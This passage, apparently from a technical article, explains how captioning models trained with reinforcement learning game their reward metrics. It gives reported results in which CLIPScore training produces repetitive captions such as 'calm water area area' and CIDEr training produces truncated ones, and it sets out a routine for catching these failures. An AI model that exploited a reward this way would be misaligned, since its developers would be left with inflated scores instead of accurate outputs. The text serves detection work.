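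Image generation has the same problem, since even the refined judge that Hong and colleagues built was wrong on about one pair in five. More generally, outputs can be designed to get inflated scores from a multimodal judge. Stronger judges than the ones in these studies are now available and probably make fewer mistakes, but captioning models are improving too, and a more capable one may be better at finding the mistakes that remain.

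### A monitoring routine

Every reward here has some known weakness, so a developer should track other signals during training. Before reinforcement learning, the developer should set aside a few thousand images and measure all the signals on the model's captions for them. Repeating the measurements at every saved checkpoint then shows what the training has changed.

1. **Caption length.** Record the average and the share of captions that reach the length limit. A steady change in either direction is a warning, since one of CapRL's judges made captions collapse and the other made them swell.
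2. **Repeated n-grams.** Count repeated single words and repeated sequences of two to four words. The longer sequences are better evidence of padding. It costs almost nothing to count captions that end in a preposition or an article as well.
3. **A metric not used in training.** It should rest on a different model from the reward and, where possible, do a different job. A reward based on answering questions needs a check for false claims, and a reward for correctness needs a check for missing facts.
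4. **A sample for people to read.** Compare captions with their images, because a false detail in a fluent sentence leaves no trace in the counts. If a flaw affects 5% of captions, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Add some of the highest-scoring captions and some on which the metrics disagree.

Sarto and colleagues' results show how these signals can diverge. Each column gives the scores of the same captioning model, with ViT-B/32 features, before reinforcement learning or after training on the reward named at the top. Polos is a learned metric that also uses reference captions.

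| Signal | Before | CLIPScore | PAC-S++ | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.755 | 0.844 | 0.813 | 0.751 |
| PAC-S++ | 0.712 | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.714 |
| Polos | 0.651 | 0.635 | 0.658 | 0.651 |
| CIDEr | 112.4 | 1.1 | 36.3 | 129.6 |
| Repeated words per caption | 1.47 | 12.23 | 5.13 | 1.32 |
| Repeated four-word sequences per caption | 0.005 | 0.795 | 0.229 | 0.004 |
| Captions with a bad ending (%) | 0.3 | 99.2 | 0.7 | 24.7 |

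The CLIPScore run raised the reward by 12% but made the captions much more repetitive. They contained eight times as many repeated words as before, and enough repeated four-word sequences for most captions to have one or for some to have several. A typical caption describes people looking at "calm water area area". A developer watching only the reward would consider the run a success. A rise in PAC-S++ would seem to support that conclusion, but PAC-S++ also relies on CLIP. Polos fell, but by so little that the developer might dismiss the change as noise.

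The CIDEr run shows why no single warning sign is enough. CIDEr and PAC-S++ rose and repetition fell, but about a quarter of the captions broke off early, as in "Three people sitting on a bench on a." Among the metrics, only the count of bad endings revealed the problem, though a few minutes of reading the captions would have too.

When the reward keeps rising while another signal worsens at two checkpoints in a row, the developer should pause the run and read captions from before and after the change. A fall in CIDEr alone may only mean that the captions have become more detailed. If the captions are worse, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and strengthen the drift penalty or change the reward. The bad captions are worth keeping, since a person has checked them and they can serve as negatives for repairing the metric.
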